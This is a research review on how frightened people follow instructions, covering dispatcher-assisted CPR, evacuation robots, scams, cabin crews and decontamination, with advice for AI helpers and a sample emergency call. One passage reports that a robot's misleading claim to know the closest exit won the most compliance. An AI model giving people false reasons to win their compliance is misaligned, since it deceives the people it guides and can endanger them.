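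Much of this evidence comes from survivors. People who died after being trampled or left behind cannot give interviews, and survivors who pushed past others have a reason to decline one or leave that part out. Researchers also measured identification after the event, so helping may have created the sense of belonging instead of following from it. These problems weaken the explanation more than the finding that people help each other, which researchers have made in many kinds of disaster and with several methods.

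Officials who expect panic may bring about some of the trouble they fear. Event stewards use code words for a fire so that the public will not understand. Drury and colleagues searched 47 British guidance documents on emergencies and crowd safety and found the word "panic" in nine. Some of these advised managers to be cautious about informing the public openly. Of 19 guides to decontamination after chemical or similar incidents, only ten discussed how the public might behave, and the guidance emphasized controlling people more than communicating with them.

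People who sense that officials are withholding information become more anxious and have less reason to follow instructions. In past decontamination incidents, for example, poor communication made people less willing to comply. Officials can then take the resistance as proof of panic and tighten control. The evidence that missing information raises anxiety is better than the evidence for the rest of this sequence, because the reviews of guidance analysed documents and did not observe emergencies. Still, it is fairly clear that an automated warning system should not describe a fire as a "technical issue" to keep people calm, because that takes away their reason to leave.

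### Cardiac-arrest calls with distressed callers

The Copenhagen recordings allow a more exact comparison because every caller faced the same task. Tuffley and colleagues looked at what happened after the dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest.

| Outcome | Distressed callers (211) | Other callers (444) |
|---|---|---|
| Chest compressions began | 76.8% | 73.9% |
| Median time to first compression | 164 seconds | 146 seconds |
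| Any barrier to CPR | 58.3% | 43.2% |
| Could not move the patient | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| Caller refused | 10.0% | 5.9% |
| Caller left the phone | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Patient obviously dead | 4.7% | 4.3% |

Distressed callers met more barriers, but chest compressions began about as often as with other callers. The published comparison of compressions is very imprecise. The odds that compressions began were 2.18 times as high with a distressed caller as with any other caller, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 7.64. That range is compatible with anything from a modest drop in the odds to a very large rise.

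The ratio also doesn't match the study's counts. Compressions began in 162 of 211 calls from distressed callers and 328 of 444 other calls, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.17 and an interval from roughly 0.80 to 1.72. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The regression may have left out most of the 165 calls without compressions, since counting only about twenty of them would produce an interval as wide as the published one. The raw counts are consistent with anything from about four percentage points fewer distressed callers starting compressions to about ten points more. That range rules out a large drop in cooperation but does not show that distress helps.

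The 18-second delay is also uncertain. If distress made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. Dispatchers began their instructions slightly sooner with distressed callers (112 seconds against 119), so any real delay arose between hearing the instruction and carrying it out. The difference in barriers is much more certain, with an odds ratio of 1.83 and an interval from 1.32 to 2.56. The difference in refusals is based on 21 callers in one group and 26 in the other, and its interval (0.96 to 3.23) just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

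It is hard to say how much of this is due to distress. Distressed callers were mostly relatives and rarely professionals. They were also more often alone than other callers (59% against 38%), which could by itself explain why more of them could not move the patient. Tuffley and colleagues did not adjust for the caller's sex, relationship to the patient or being alone, because they considered these not directly related to whether compressions began. That reasoning is hard to accept, because a lone caller has nobody to help lift the patient.

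The patient's age complicates the comparison further. Patients with a distressed caller had a median age of 68.5, against 78 for the others, and their hearts restarted more often (35% against 25%). Tuffley and colleagues say moderate arousal may improve performance, but they also note that younger patients would be expected to do better anyway. Callers may also try harder for a younger patient.

Dispatchers also helped distressed callers more often. They kept encouraging 62% of distressed callers, compared with 54% of the others, and explained the speed and depth of compressions to 65%, compared with 57%. Without this extra help, distressed callers might have done worse. But in the Taiwanese study that used the original five-level scale, the most distressed callers started compressions sooner than the rest. Neither study supports assuming that a screaming caller cannot help.

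### Why callers do not act

Refusal was a small part of the problem in Copenhagen, where in each group more than three times as many callers could not move the patient as refused to try. Call-takers in Britain describe a similar mix of problems. For *All sorts of colours of emotions*, Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 of them at seven ambulance dispatch centres. Nearly all named the same four obstacles to CPR: callers' strong emotions, physical problems, doubt about whether the patient needed CPR, and fear of doing harm.

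Over the phone, callers can sound as if they are refusing an instruction when they cannot hear it, cannot do it, do not believe it is right, or will not do it. A helper can sort these cases by what the caller would need in order to act.

A caller may not hear instructions because they are screaming or have dropped the phone. One call-taker counted compressions aloud to a screaming woman and recalled, "I'm not even sure she's got the phone to her ear." Others said that callers mistook "breathing" for "bleeding", especially where there was a language barrier. Giving better reasons doesn't help in these cases, because the caller hasn't taken in the request. A chat assistant has the same problem when the person has dropped their phone and hasn't read its message. Whether by phone or chat, the best sign that someone hasn't taken in a request is that they don't reply or their replies don't fit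 the questions.

A caller may understand an instruction perfectly but be physically unable to follow it. One call-taker described a caller who weighed nine stone (about 57 kilograms) trying to move a man who weighed fifteen stone (about 95 kilograms). Patients may be wedged between furniture or sitting in cars. Callers are often old or ill, and some have a heart condition or asthma that limits how long they can keep up compressions. Repeating the instruction more firmly wastes time, because the caller needs a different way to do it or someone to help.

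Some callers think CPR is wrong for the patient because they believe the patient is still breathing, is already dead or will be hurt. Callers often say that someone has died when CPR could still work. British call-takers withhold CPR instructions only in a few situations, such as when a caller says without prompting that the patient is cold and stiff in a warm room. Some care-home staff believed that the rule against lifting residents who had fallen also ruled out CPR. For these callers, a short reason is worth the time because information can change their minds.

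Finally, a caller may hear and understand the instructions, be able to follow them, and still decline. Sometimes the caller is right to do so. For example, the patient may be terminally ill, or may have a formal decision against resuscitation on record that the call-taker cannot see. A system that treats every refusal as a symptom of fear would press these callers to do something the patient had refused.

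People leaving a building may also have priorities other than escape. In *Nudging or Waiting?* (2023), Hu, Ryu and colleagues had 20 participants escape from a smoke-filled virtual school within three minutes. Participants earned money for objects they collected on the way, but lost it all if they failed to get out. One robot kept heading for the exit and came back only when it lost sight of the person. Another stayed beside the person until they signalled they were ready. On the first attempt, the robot that kept moving got people out more effectively, and the waiting robot caused more mental effort and more physical conflicts. On the second attempt, when people knew the task, the difference disappeared. Because the experimenters paid people to delay, the result is more about competing aims than about fear. It suggests that taking the lead is most useful with people who have never faced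 the situation.

The call-takers' accounts are weak evidence in one respect, because nobody asked the callers. A caller who seemed not to listen may have been dragging someone across the floor. An AI system faces the same uncertainty and can reduce it by asking the person one short question about what is stopping them.

Four of the call-takers, one of whom had guided a seven-year-old, said that children were easier to instruct than adults, probably because they question less. Children's readiness to follow instructions could save a life in a confirmed cardiac arrest, where the instruction is sound, but they would follow a bad instruction just as readily.

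### Agreeing after sudden relief

The best-known experiments on over-compliance test people whose fear has just ended. In *Techniques of Social Influence*, Dolinski (2016) describes a series that he and Ryszard Nawrat published in 1998. Some drivers who had parked illegally came back to find what looked like a police ticket under the windscreen wiper but was really an advertisement for a hair tonic or an appeal for blood donors. Other drivers found the same paper taped to the car door, where the police never leave tickets, and others found nothing. A student then asked each driver to fill in a questionnaire about traffic. Of the 100 drivers who had been briefly alarmed, 62 agreed, compared with 37 of the 100 with paper on the door and 18 of the 50 with no paper.

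Fear alone does not make people more compliant. *Two for the seesaw* (Dolinski, 2011) describes an experiment in which school students expected electric shocks for mistakes in a learning task. Researchers then told some of them that they would throw darts instead. While the students waited, a young woman asked them to help with a charity event for an orphanage. Those who had just been relieved were the most willing, while those who still expected shocks were less willing than students who had not been frightened. A person in the middle of an emergency is therefore not necessarily compliant, and the risk of following instructions too readily may rise just as the danger seems to pass.

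Dolinski and Nawrat attribute the effect to mindlessness, a state in which people respond out of habit without examining the situation. Fear starts a programme of action, such as stopping, watching or running. When the threat vanishes, this programme no longer has a purpose, and another has yet to begin. Until it does, people fall back on familiar rules, such as agreeing to a polite request.

To test this, the researchers blew a police whistle at some people crossing a road illegally, who turned round and found no officer. A collector then asked for money from them and from others who had crossed undisturbed. The collector gave no reason, an empty reason ("because we have to collect as much money as possible") or a real one (a holiday camp for disabled children). The table shows how many gave money without asking questions.

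| Reason given | After the whistle | No whistle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 11.3% |
| Empty | 76.0% | 15.1% |
| Real | 71.9% | 58.5% |

The quality of the collector's reason mattered to people who had not heard the whistle, but an empty reason worked as well as a real one on those who had. When the collector gave the empty reason, only 8% of people who had heard the whistle asked for more information, compared with 57% of those who had not.

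Other results fit this explanation. People who had just felt relief solved fewer sums and took longer to pick out a face whose expression differed from the rest. In a driving simulator, drivers often made a simple mistake immediately after avoiding a collision. In another experiment, a man who appeared to be blind grabbed people by the shoulder as they left a shopping centre. When he only apologised, 53% of them agreed to fill in a questionnaire, compared with 30% of people he had not touched. When he also asked how long it was until a time about three and a half hours away, 30% agreed.

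Dolinski takes this as evidence that the calculation got people thinking again. But answering also took time, and he believes the confused state is short, so the effect may have worn off while people looked at their watches. Either way, a brief pause with a question removed the effect.

Another explanation is that people agree to requests after sudden relief because the relief is confusing and saying yes ends at least one uncertainty. This motive should be stronger in people with a high need for closure, who want firm answers and dislike ambiguity. To test this, Dolinski, Dolinska and Bar-Tal (2017), in *Cognitive Structuring and Its Cognitive-Motivational Determinants as an Explanatory Framework*, measured the need for closure in 120 students. A woman then asked some of them whether they had lost a wallet. They checked their pockets, saw that the wallet was not theirs, and heard a request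 to help with a university anniversary. Relief clearly raised the number of hours offered by students with a high need for closure, but had almost no effect on those with a low need.

The support for this is partial. Need for closure made a significant difference to the hours students offered, but not to whether they agreed at all (p = 0.08), and the researchers didn't measure how uncertain the students felt. Dolinski and colleagues present the two explanations as complementary. Both could be true, with lost concentration making it hard to examine a request and the wish for certainty making it unpleasant to try. More experiments support mindlessness than need for closure, which has one, but need for closure could explain why some people resist.

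All of these were minor scares followed by small, mostly charitable requests. Even so, helpers often provide this kind of relief. In Case B, suppose a doctor has ruled out a heart attack and the assistant passes on the news. The next few minutes are a poor time to ask the person for anything unrelated, such as permission to store their medical details. Their agreement would be weak evidence of what they want, whether or not a helper may ever make use of fear.

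### Fear in scams

One of these experiments resembles the opening of a fraud. Nawrat and Dolinski had a woman phone randomly chosen people, pretending to work for a telecommunications company. As Dolinski recounts, she told some of them that they had underpaid and would soon owe the difference. She then asked half of this group for their address and said that the debt belonged to another customer with the same surname. Next, she asked everyone to move the receiver to the other ear, a pointless request that she said would test the sound. People seldom complied if she had mentioned no debt or had let them go on believing they owed it, but they complied far more often if she had told them the debt wasn't theirs. The same happened when she promised a refund and then withdrew it, so a sudden reversal can matter even when the original emotion is pleasant.

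In Case C, however, the false police officer keeps up the threat until the money has moved, and the phone experiment found little compliance while the threat remained. The difference probably lies in what the caller asks for. Moving a receiver does nothing about a debt, but the fraudster presents the transfer as the way to safety. If fear prepares people to escape, he has given them what looks like a way to do so. He also offers relief in advance by claiming that the savings will be secure once they reach the new account.

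His other methods have some experimental support. In the "good cop, bad cop" interrogation routine, the friendly officer usually gives the suspect an argument for confessing, such as that it is the suspect's only chance. When Dolinski and Szczucka added a spoken argument to the relief procedure, compliance rose further. The man in Case C plays both roles, presenting the threat, the rescue and the reason for accepting it.

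Ellen Langer concluded that people start paying attention when inattention would have serious enough consequences. In her classic study with colleagues, people let a stranger jump the queue at a photocopier for an empty reason if he had five copies to make, but the reason began to matter when he had twenty. Dolinski doubts that this protects someone after a fright, because they are then short of mental capacity, and motivation cannot supply it. Drivers make silly mistakes after a near miss, for example, although they have every reason to concentrate.

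We can't tell from this research how many frightened people would transfer their savings, because no participant stood to lose more than a little time or money. But the research does give an assistant a reason to ask the person in Case C a question that takes a little thought, such as how they could reach the police on a number the caller hadn't given them. This interrupts the caller's script, takes time, and may reveal the fraud.

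### Following a robot out of a building

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech, reports a trial that became the standard example of misplaced trust in machines. All 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated fire, although it had just guided half of them badly. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led volunteers to a conference room. For some of them, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The team then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had used to come in.

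The 26 people who followed the robot were not clearly over-compliant. Smoke filled the way they had come, and people in real fires often ignore a nearby emergency exit in favour of a familiar entrance. Many of them might have gone the same way after thinking it over. Smaller follow-up tests give better evidence of over-compliance. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most participants still did not leave by the safe way they knew. Some tried to follow the robot's direction even though furniture blocked the room.

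Later physical trials at Pennsylvania State University replicated the finding that people readily follow a robot in an emergency. Nayyar and Wagner (2023) describe the procedure in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. A robot led each person to a cubicle to read an article, and a smoke alarm then went off without warning. The person could follow robot guidance to an unfamiliar exit or leave the way they had come. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 95% of 112 participants followed the guidance. The basic procedure did not include a stage where the robot failed, so the trials do not show how readily people would follow an unreliable robot.

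Simulations have produced very different results. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner had 480 people take part in an evacuation simulated on a computer screen. Some had a robot that led them to the exit, while others had a chain of stationary robots that pointed the way. They also varied whether the robot had made an earlier mistake and whether a crowd was running toward another exit. The table shows the share of participants who followed the robot.

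| Robot | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Leads, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Leads, earlier mistake | 60% | 12% |
| Points, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Points, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

Here a mistake did reduce trust, and a crowd reduced it more. Other people also mattered in *A Virtual Reality Exit Choice Experiment* (2025), in which Lu, Rodriguez and colleagues analysed 1,048 choices by 131 people during a simulated metro station fire. Fire wardens' instructions and other people's movements both changed which exit people chose, and the wardens' influence could depend on how much authority people thought the wardens had.

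People trust physical robots much more than simulated ones. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that felt danger raises trust, because people in danger may hand over responsibility to the machine. A more ordinary explanation is that participants in a university building assume the experimenters want them to follow the robot and would not let them come to harm. The trials cannot separate these explanations, because the in-person participants differed from the online ones in both respects. Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, still concludes that people tend to overtrust robots. That seems fair for someone alone with a robot that looks official, but it is much less certain for someone in a crowd heading the other way.

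Giving reasons can win back some of the lost trust, whether or not the reasons are good. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used the same simulation, with a robot that had made a mistake and a crowd running the other way. With no message, 12% of people followed the robot. This rose to 22% when the robot simply invited them to follow and 25% when it added "because I am a robot", but neither rise was statistically significant. When the reason was "because I am an emergency robot", 32% followed, and with "because I know the closest exit", 44% did. The group with no message came from the earlier experiment, so comparisons with it are weaker than comparisons within one randomised trial.

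A much longer explanation persuaded no more people than the short message about the closest exit, and it added about seven seconds to the evacuation. The short message was the most successful, but it was misleading, because the robot's exit and the one the crowd was using were the same distance away. A designer who judged messages only by how many people followed them would have kept it.

### Compliance and good advice

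How readily people should follow a helper depends on how often it is correct. Suppose 100 people each get directions from a robot that is correct 70% of the time. People who follow correct directions or reject wrong ones escape, and the rest do not. If 95% follow the robot whether it is correct or not, 68 people escape. Now suppose the robot gives people enough information to notice some of its errors, so that 80% follow it when it is correct and only 20% when it is wrong. Compliance falls to 62%, but 80 people escape.

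If the robot is right 95% of the time, the result reverses. About 90 people escape by following it almost automatically, compared with 80 if they stop to judge. In this invented example, the two approaches save the same number when the robot is right about 83% of the time. A call-taker who has established that a patient is unresponsive and not breathing normally has good evidence and can reasonably press for compressions. A chat assistant with only one frightened message to go on should make it easier for the person to disagree. In Case C, the person may comply fully with the false police officer, but argue with a good assistant and delay the transfer.

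## Giving instructions that a frightened person can carry out

After a helper works out what needs to be done, a frightened person, who is often alone, still has to do it. Emergency call-takers deal with this every day, so their methods are the best-developed model for an AI system. But much of what they do comes from custom, and researchers have tested little of it on real callers.

### How an emergency call runs

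The call-taker first asks where the emergency is, so that an ambulance can still set out if the line goes dead. According to the American Heart Association's *Public Safety Answering Point Recommendations*, a call-taker who has confirmed the address and knows the call is medical has enough information to send help. The ambulance can then set out while the call-taker asks more questions.

The call-taker next asks whether the patient is conscious and breathing normally. The American Heart Association warns that some callers do not know the word "conscious", so "Is he awake?" is safer. If the answer to both questions is no, the call-taker moves straight to CPR. English ambulance services now ask some screening questions before they take the address, to find cardiac arrests sooner. *A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* found that these early questions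 often caused trouble for both callers and call-takers. Asking them first also means that the call-taker may have no address if the call drops early.

In a typical script from the Arizona Department of Health Services, the call-taker then tells the caller to bring the phone to the patient, lay the patient flat on the floor and kneel beside them. The caller puts the heel of one hand on the centre of the chest and the other hand on top, and pushes hard and fast with straight arms while counting aloud. The call-taker corrects the speed and promises to stay on the phone. A related Arizona script tells call-takers to be "CALM and ASSERTIVE".

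Most of these instructions ask for one physical act, which the caller can finish and report before hearing the next. Counting aloud keeps the caller in rhythm and lets the call-taker hear whether the caller is still pushing, and how fast. The American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* sets targets for call-takers, measured from the start of the call, of 90 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest and 150 seconds to get the first compression.

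*Interventions used with Dispatcher-assisted CPR* (Dainty, Debaty and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 31 studies of ways to improve dispatcher-assisted CPR, about half of them simulations. Simpler wording has some of the best support. In one comparison of real calls, compressions began sooner after a service replaced "push 100 times a minute 5 cm deep" with "push hard and fast". In one trial on manikins, a metronome brought the compression rate closer to the target but made more compressions too shallow. In another, encouragement improved the rate but not the depth. Asking people to undress the patient first delayed compressions without improving them. Dainty and colleagues judged that most of these measures had too little evidence even to justify a full systematic review.

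### Where callers get stuck

Starting CPR requires at least two separate acts, and different things delay each. Farquharson, Johnston and colleagues analysed 200 randomly chosen calls to the Scottish Ambulance Service in *What factors delay initiation of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* (2026). Callers took a median of 40 seconds to get the patient flat after being told to, and a median of 50 seconds to start CPR after being told to begin. The longest delays were over eleven minutes and over seven minutes, respectively.

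The table compares median times, in seconds, for callers who did and did not express each concern or emotion. A dash means there was no clear difference.

| Caller's concern or emotion | Getting the patient flat (with / without) | Starting CPR (with / without) |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of doing harm | 92 / 36 | 110 / 51 |
| Doubt about own physical ability | 101 / 26 | 55 / 49 |
| Upset | 65 / 34 | – |
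| Not knowing how to do CPR | – | 127 / 49 |
| Anger | – | 100 / 50 |

Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers ran about fifty comparisons and several involved few callers. It is also unclear whether being upset slowed callers down or whether difficulties, such as being unable to move a husband, upset them. Callers whom the researchers coded as panicking were not detectably slower at either step.

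Still, the pattern suggests that a helper should address each worry at the step it affects. The helper should say "I'll tell you how" just before compressions, because callers who didn't know how to do CPR were slower to start it, but not clearly slower to get the patient flat. Doubts about strength arise earlier and are often unfounded, since 50 of the 66 callers who voiced them went on to perform CPR. When a caller really can't move the patient, *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Imbriaco, Galazzi and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting the caller start CPR without repositioning the patient. One study in the review found that trouble with repositioning added about 90 seconds.

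### "We need to start CPR" and "Do you want to try CPR?"

The wording of a request can also affect whether people agree to it. *We're going to do CPR* (Riou, Ball and colleagues, 2018) studied 424 emergency calls in which the dispatcher had recognised a cardiac arrest. When dispatchers said something like "we are going to do CPR", 97% of callers agreed, compared with 84% for "we need to do CPR" and 43% for "do you want to do CPR?"

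One explanation is that the question requires the caller to make a decision. She has to consider whether she is strong enough, whether she might hurt him and whether it is too late, while fear makes it harder to weigh things up. The statement gives her something to do, and "we" makes clear that she will not be doing it alone. "Do you want to" may also make CPR sound optional.

However, the wording was not randomly assigned. Dispatchers may have asked "do you want to" mainly when a caller already sounded reluctant or the patient seemed beyond help, and those callers would have agreed less often whatever the wording. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than the gap between 97% and 43%. Even a modest effect would justify changing the wording, because the change takes no extra time.

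A caller can still refuse after "we need to start CPR", and the helper has to listen to the reason. In 66 of the calls, the caller at first declined. Dispatchers who tried again eventually got agreement in 25 of them. A reasonable rule for an AI system is to ask about facts, such as whether the patient is breathing normally, and to state the action when the facts make it clear. The system can ask what the person wants when there is a real choice.

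### Repetitive persistence

Some callers are too distressed to take in an instruction the first time. Dispatch trainers teach a technique for this called repetitive persistence. The training article *Repetitive Persistence* (Darata, 2021) breaks it down into four rules. The call-taker repeats the request if necessary, gives a reason that matters to the caller, uses exactly the same words each time, and keeps the same volume and tone. Darata's example is "Bob, I need you to listen very carefully so we can help your son."

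When someone ignores them, most people rephrase or raise their voice instead of repeating the same words in the same tone. In *Stay Calm and Pick Up Signs to Understand the Cause*, a study of nurses handling difficult emergency calls, nurses who changed their tone mostly became higher-pitched and more irritated, often with callers who were offensive or had taken drugs. According to Darata, a caller hears any change in wording or tone as a sign that the call-taker is unsure, which makes the situation seem more hopeless. Repetition may also help because a person who caught only half the sentence can catch the rest the next time, whereas they would have to understand a new sentence from the beginning.

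Darata calls repetitive persistence the most effective way to bring a caller's anxiety under control but cites no trial, and there appears to be none. The review by Dainty and colleagues, which covers work from 2000 to 2023, includes no study of the technique. The nearest evidence is the 25 callers who agreed to CPR after first declining, but dispatchers may have persuaded them with new arguments instead of repeating the same words. Repetitive persistence is therefore plausible professional advice without direct evidence. It is also meant for truly hysterical callers, who Darata says make up under 4% of callers.

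Some practitioners have found that the reason given for an instruction can backfire. Anselmo (2026), in *Responding To Reluctant Callers*, draws on 16 years in an emergency centre and objects to the common line "I need you to answer these questions so I can send help." A frightened caller hears that help will not come until the questions are over, and starts fighting the call-taker. Anselmo prefers to say first that officers are on their way, and then that the questions will help the officers when they arrive. She objects to the reason because it serves the call-taker's procedure, so her criticism does not weaken the case for repeating an instruction.

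Repetition helps only people who have not taken the message in. If two or three repetitions change nothing, the helper should ask what is stopping the caller or try to reach someone else. A call-taker quoted in *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* said that call-takers should ask for another person when a screaming caller could not be calmed.

Repeating an instruction in the same words and tone is hard for people but easy for software, if its designers prevent it from rephrasing. Repetition probably works less well in a text chat, because the first message is still on the screen and an identical second one may look like a fault. Asking a short question such as "Is he flat on his back?" would show whether the person has read the instruction.

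### Assertive crews on aircraft

The clearest experimental evidence for a forceful manner comes from simulated aircraft evacuations. Helen Muir of Cranfield University ran them for the British and American aviation regulators, and Learmount reported the results in *Flight International*. Volunteers left a Boeing 737 cabin simulator through a single door. To make them compete as passengers might in a real emergency, Muir paid a bonus to the first 75% to get out. The table shows how long those volunteers took on average.

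| Cabin crew | Time for the first 75% to leave |
|---|---|
| Two assertive | 57.97 seconds |
| One assertive | 63.2 seconds |
| Two non-assertive | 76.59 seconds |
| None | 79.68 seconds |

Two assertive crew members cut evacuation time by 27% compared with no crew, while two non-assertive ones cut it by only 4%. Even one assertive crew member helped more than two non-assertive ones. Muir also ran a version in which everyone earned a bonus if the cabin was empty within 90 seconds. In that version, evacuation took longer with a non-assertive crew than with no crew, perhaps because passengers waited for directions that the crew didn't give.

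In these trials, "assertive" crew called passengers to the exits and pushed them through as quickly as possible, without being aggressive. The pushing may account for much of the gain, and a chat assistant or phone line cannot push anyone. The volunteers were also competing for money, which reproduces the crush at the door better than it reproduces fear.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Evacuation commands for optimal passenger management* summarises later Cranfield work in which lower cabin partitions let passengers see the crew's gestures and the exit. These passengers found it much easier to leave their seats and move along the aisles. The work also found that commands to use the exit two at a time made evacuations more orderly but slower. Questionnaires showed that passengers had a poor understanding of why they might have to take certain actions. A guide robot or a building's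 warning system could make the exit easier to see by lighting it up or pointing to it while giving instructions.

### Explaining decontamination

By contrast, an experiment on chemical incidents seems to support giving people more explanation. Decontamination means washing a harmful substance off people's skin, usually in a shower tent after they have undressed. In *Effective Responder Communication Improves Efficiency and Psychological Outcomes*, Carter, Drury and colleagues (2014) asked 111 students to imagine a chemical release in a lecture theatre. After a 20-minute wait, firefighters in protective suits took the students, who wore swimwear, through a real decontamination unit in a university car park.

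One group heard why decontamination would protect their health, what the firefighters were doing, and exactly what to do in the shower. The second heard the same practical details without the health reasons, and the third heard only basic instructions. The firefighters were also told to be as helpful as possible with the first group and to offer the others nothing extra. Each shower run was meant to take nine and a half minutes, because a shorter wash may leave the chemical on the skin and a longer one delays the people waiting.

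| Measure | Reasons and practical detail (42 people) | Practical detail only (32) | Brief instructions (37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time through the shower | 10 min 48 s | 14 min 50 s | 11 min 50 s |
| Gap between fastest and slowest run | 1 min 30 s | 6 min 30 s | 11 min 18 s |
| Reported feeling confused | 12% | 38% | 24% |
| Nervous because of poor communication | 0% | 38% | 21% |
| Perceived legitimacy, before → after | 6.15 → 6.41 | 6.16 → 5.01 | 5.73 → 4.85 |

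Perceived legitimacy is the belief that the responders behave fairly and respectfully, measured here on a scale with a midpoint of 4. The students began with a high opinion of the firefighters. Full communication raised it slightly, while the other two approaches lowered it by about a point. Good explanations may therefore matter mainly because they preserve the trust people already have.

Observers who watched the videos counted the fewest refusals and signs of confusion in the group that heard the reasons. But the statistically clear differences were between the brief instructions and each of the other two approaches. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people need practical detail than that they need reasons, especially for refusals.

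The design has several weaknesses. Students chose their own time slots without knowing that the slots differed, so the groups may have differed too, although their answers beforehand were similar. The conditions ran in a fixed order, with the fullest communication last, when the firefighters had had the most practice. Practice alone does not explain the results well, though, because the second group was slower and more confused than the first. The observers knew which condition they were watching, but they did not know what the study was testing. The students also noticed no difference between the two approaches with less communication, because the firefighters were unsure how much they could say in the middle condition and said too little.

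The main limitation is that nobody was in danger. The students had agreed to the shower in advance, knew that no chemical was present and reported little anxiety. Carter and colleagues argue that perceived legitimacy makes people more willing to comply, but their statistical model explained only 3% of the variation in how willing students said they would be to comply in a real incident. The evidence for the practical results is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

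### When to give reasons

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Muir compared assertive crews with passive ones, and neither kind gave explanations. Carter and colleagues compared full explanations with sparse ones, and no group faced a firefighter who shouted and pushed. In both, people did worst when staff gave them little guidance. Neither experiment shows whether a firm instruction works better with or without a reason.

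The best amount of explanation probably depends on how much time there is, whether the person can see the danger, and how much they will mind doing what is asked. Aircraft passengers may have a minute or two, but they can see smoke or fire and have little reason to mind going through a door. The students had a 20-minute wait, so explanations delayed nothing. After a real chemical release, people may feel well when strangers ask them to undress in public, so they need to hear why. They also need privacy, which explanation can't replace. *Mass Casualty Decontamination in a Chemical or Radiological/Nuclear Incident* (Carter, Amlôt and colleagues, 2016) reports that a lack of privacy can make people less cooperative.

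CPR falls between these cases. There is almost no time, and the caller can see that something is terribly wrong but may not know that the patient's heart has stopped. She also has to push hard on the chest of someone she loves. In the Scottish calls, the 8.5% of callers who voiced a fear of doing harm started CPR about 59 seconds later than the others. By a rough calculation, reassuring every caller for five seconds would save no time on average, even if it eliminated this delay, because 8.5% of 59 seconds is also about five seconds. Reassuring only the callers who voice the fear would save up to 54 seconds for each of them. Some callers are afraid but do not say so, which is an argument for including a very short reason in the instruction itself, such as "so we can help him".

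In Case C, all three conditions favour a full explanation, since refusing a supposed officer also feels risky. If the AI said only "Do not transfer the money", the person would face two conflicting commands.

### Instructions written by AI

AI systems can already produce better CPR instructions than many dispatchers, at least when the instructions are scored against checklists. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* (2026) describes a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that used two checklists based on resuscitation guidelines. The basic one covered essentials such as where to press and how fast. The advanced one added points that improve the chance of survival, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions.

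The researchers gave simulated emergencies to general models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. They then built ChatCPR, an open-source system based on dispatcher training materials, and corrected the failures they had found. They compared its instructions with those human dispatchers gave on 12 recorded emergency calls.

| Source of instructions | Test | Basic criteria met | Advanced criteria met |
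|---|---|---|---|
| General models, average | Simulated emergencies | 90% | 70% |
| ChatCPR | Simulated emergencies | 100% | 100% |
| ChatCPR | 12 real calls | 100% | 99% |
| Dispatchers | 12 real calls | 85% | 63% |

The general models scored 79% to 97% on the basic criteria and 61% to 75% on the advanced ones. Dispatchers most often fell short in assessing the patient and in explaining the depth, speed and release of compressions. ChatCPR scored higher on all 12 calls, which is fairly convincing evidence that it gave better instructions, though 12 publicly available recordings may not be typical.

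The study scored the instructions but did not test whether a frightened person could carry them out. The people on the recordings had heard only the dispatcher, not ChatCPR. A checklist also counts each correct instruction, even if the caller has no attention left for it. The manikin trial on undressing the patient shows that an extra instruction can delay the first compression. A system could therefore improve its score by adding sentences that slow people down. The published results do not show that ChatCPR does this, and its developers want to test whether people find it easy to follow.

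*DispatchMAS*, a system in which AI agents play both the dispatcher and the caller, has the same gap. A 12-year-old could read its messages, and raters judged 90% of them polite or somewhat polite. Instructions must be readable, but readability does not show what a person would do with the patient in front of them. The most relevant test of behaviour may be a small trial in the review by Dainty and colleagues. People practising on a manikin started compressions sooner with recorded instructions than with a live dispatcher, and the quality was similar. This suggests that people can follow a voice that does not converse with them, at least when no one's life is at risk.

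### Case A, line by line

This invented call applies these findings to the woman on the kitchen floor beside her husband. The helper could be a call-taker or an AI system authorized to send an ambulance.

| What the caller says or does | What the helper says next | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The call connects | "What's the address of the emergency?" | An ambulance can set out even if the call drops. |
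| "14 Mill Road. My husband's collapsed!" | "Is he awake?" | This is a plain question that she can answer by looking. |
| "No, he won't wake up." | "Is he breathing normally?" | "Normally" helps her report gasping as a problem. |
| "He's sort of gasping." | "An ambulance is on its way. Put your phone on speaker, next to him." | She learns that the questions are not holding up help, and her hands are free. |
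| "Okay. It's on speaker." | "We're going to do CPR. Lay him flat on his back so we can help him." | The helper states the action, asks for one step and gives a short reason. |
| She screams his name. | "Lay him flat on his back so we can help him." | She may not have heard, so the words and tone stay the same. |
| "He's flat." | "Good. Kneel beside him and put the heel of one hand on the centre of his chest." | She has confirmed the last step, so she is ready for the next. |
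| "I don't want to hurt him." | "You might crack a rib, but ribs heal. This is his best chance." | She has voiced a specific fear, so a true and specific answer is worth five seconds. |
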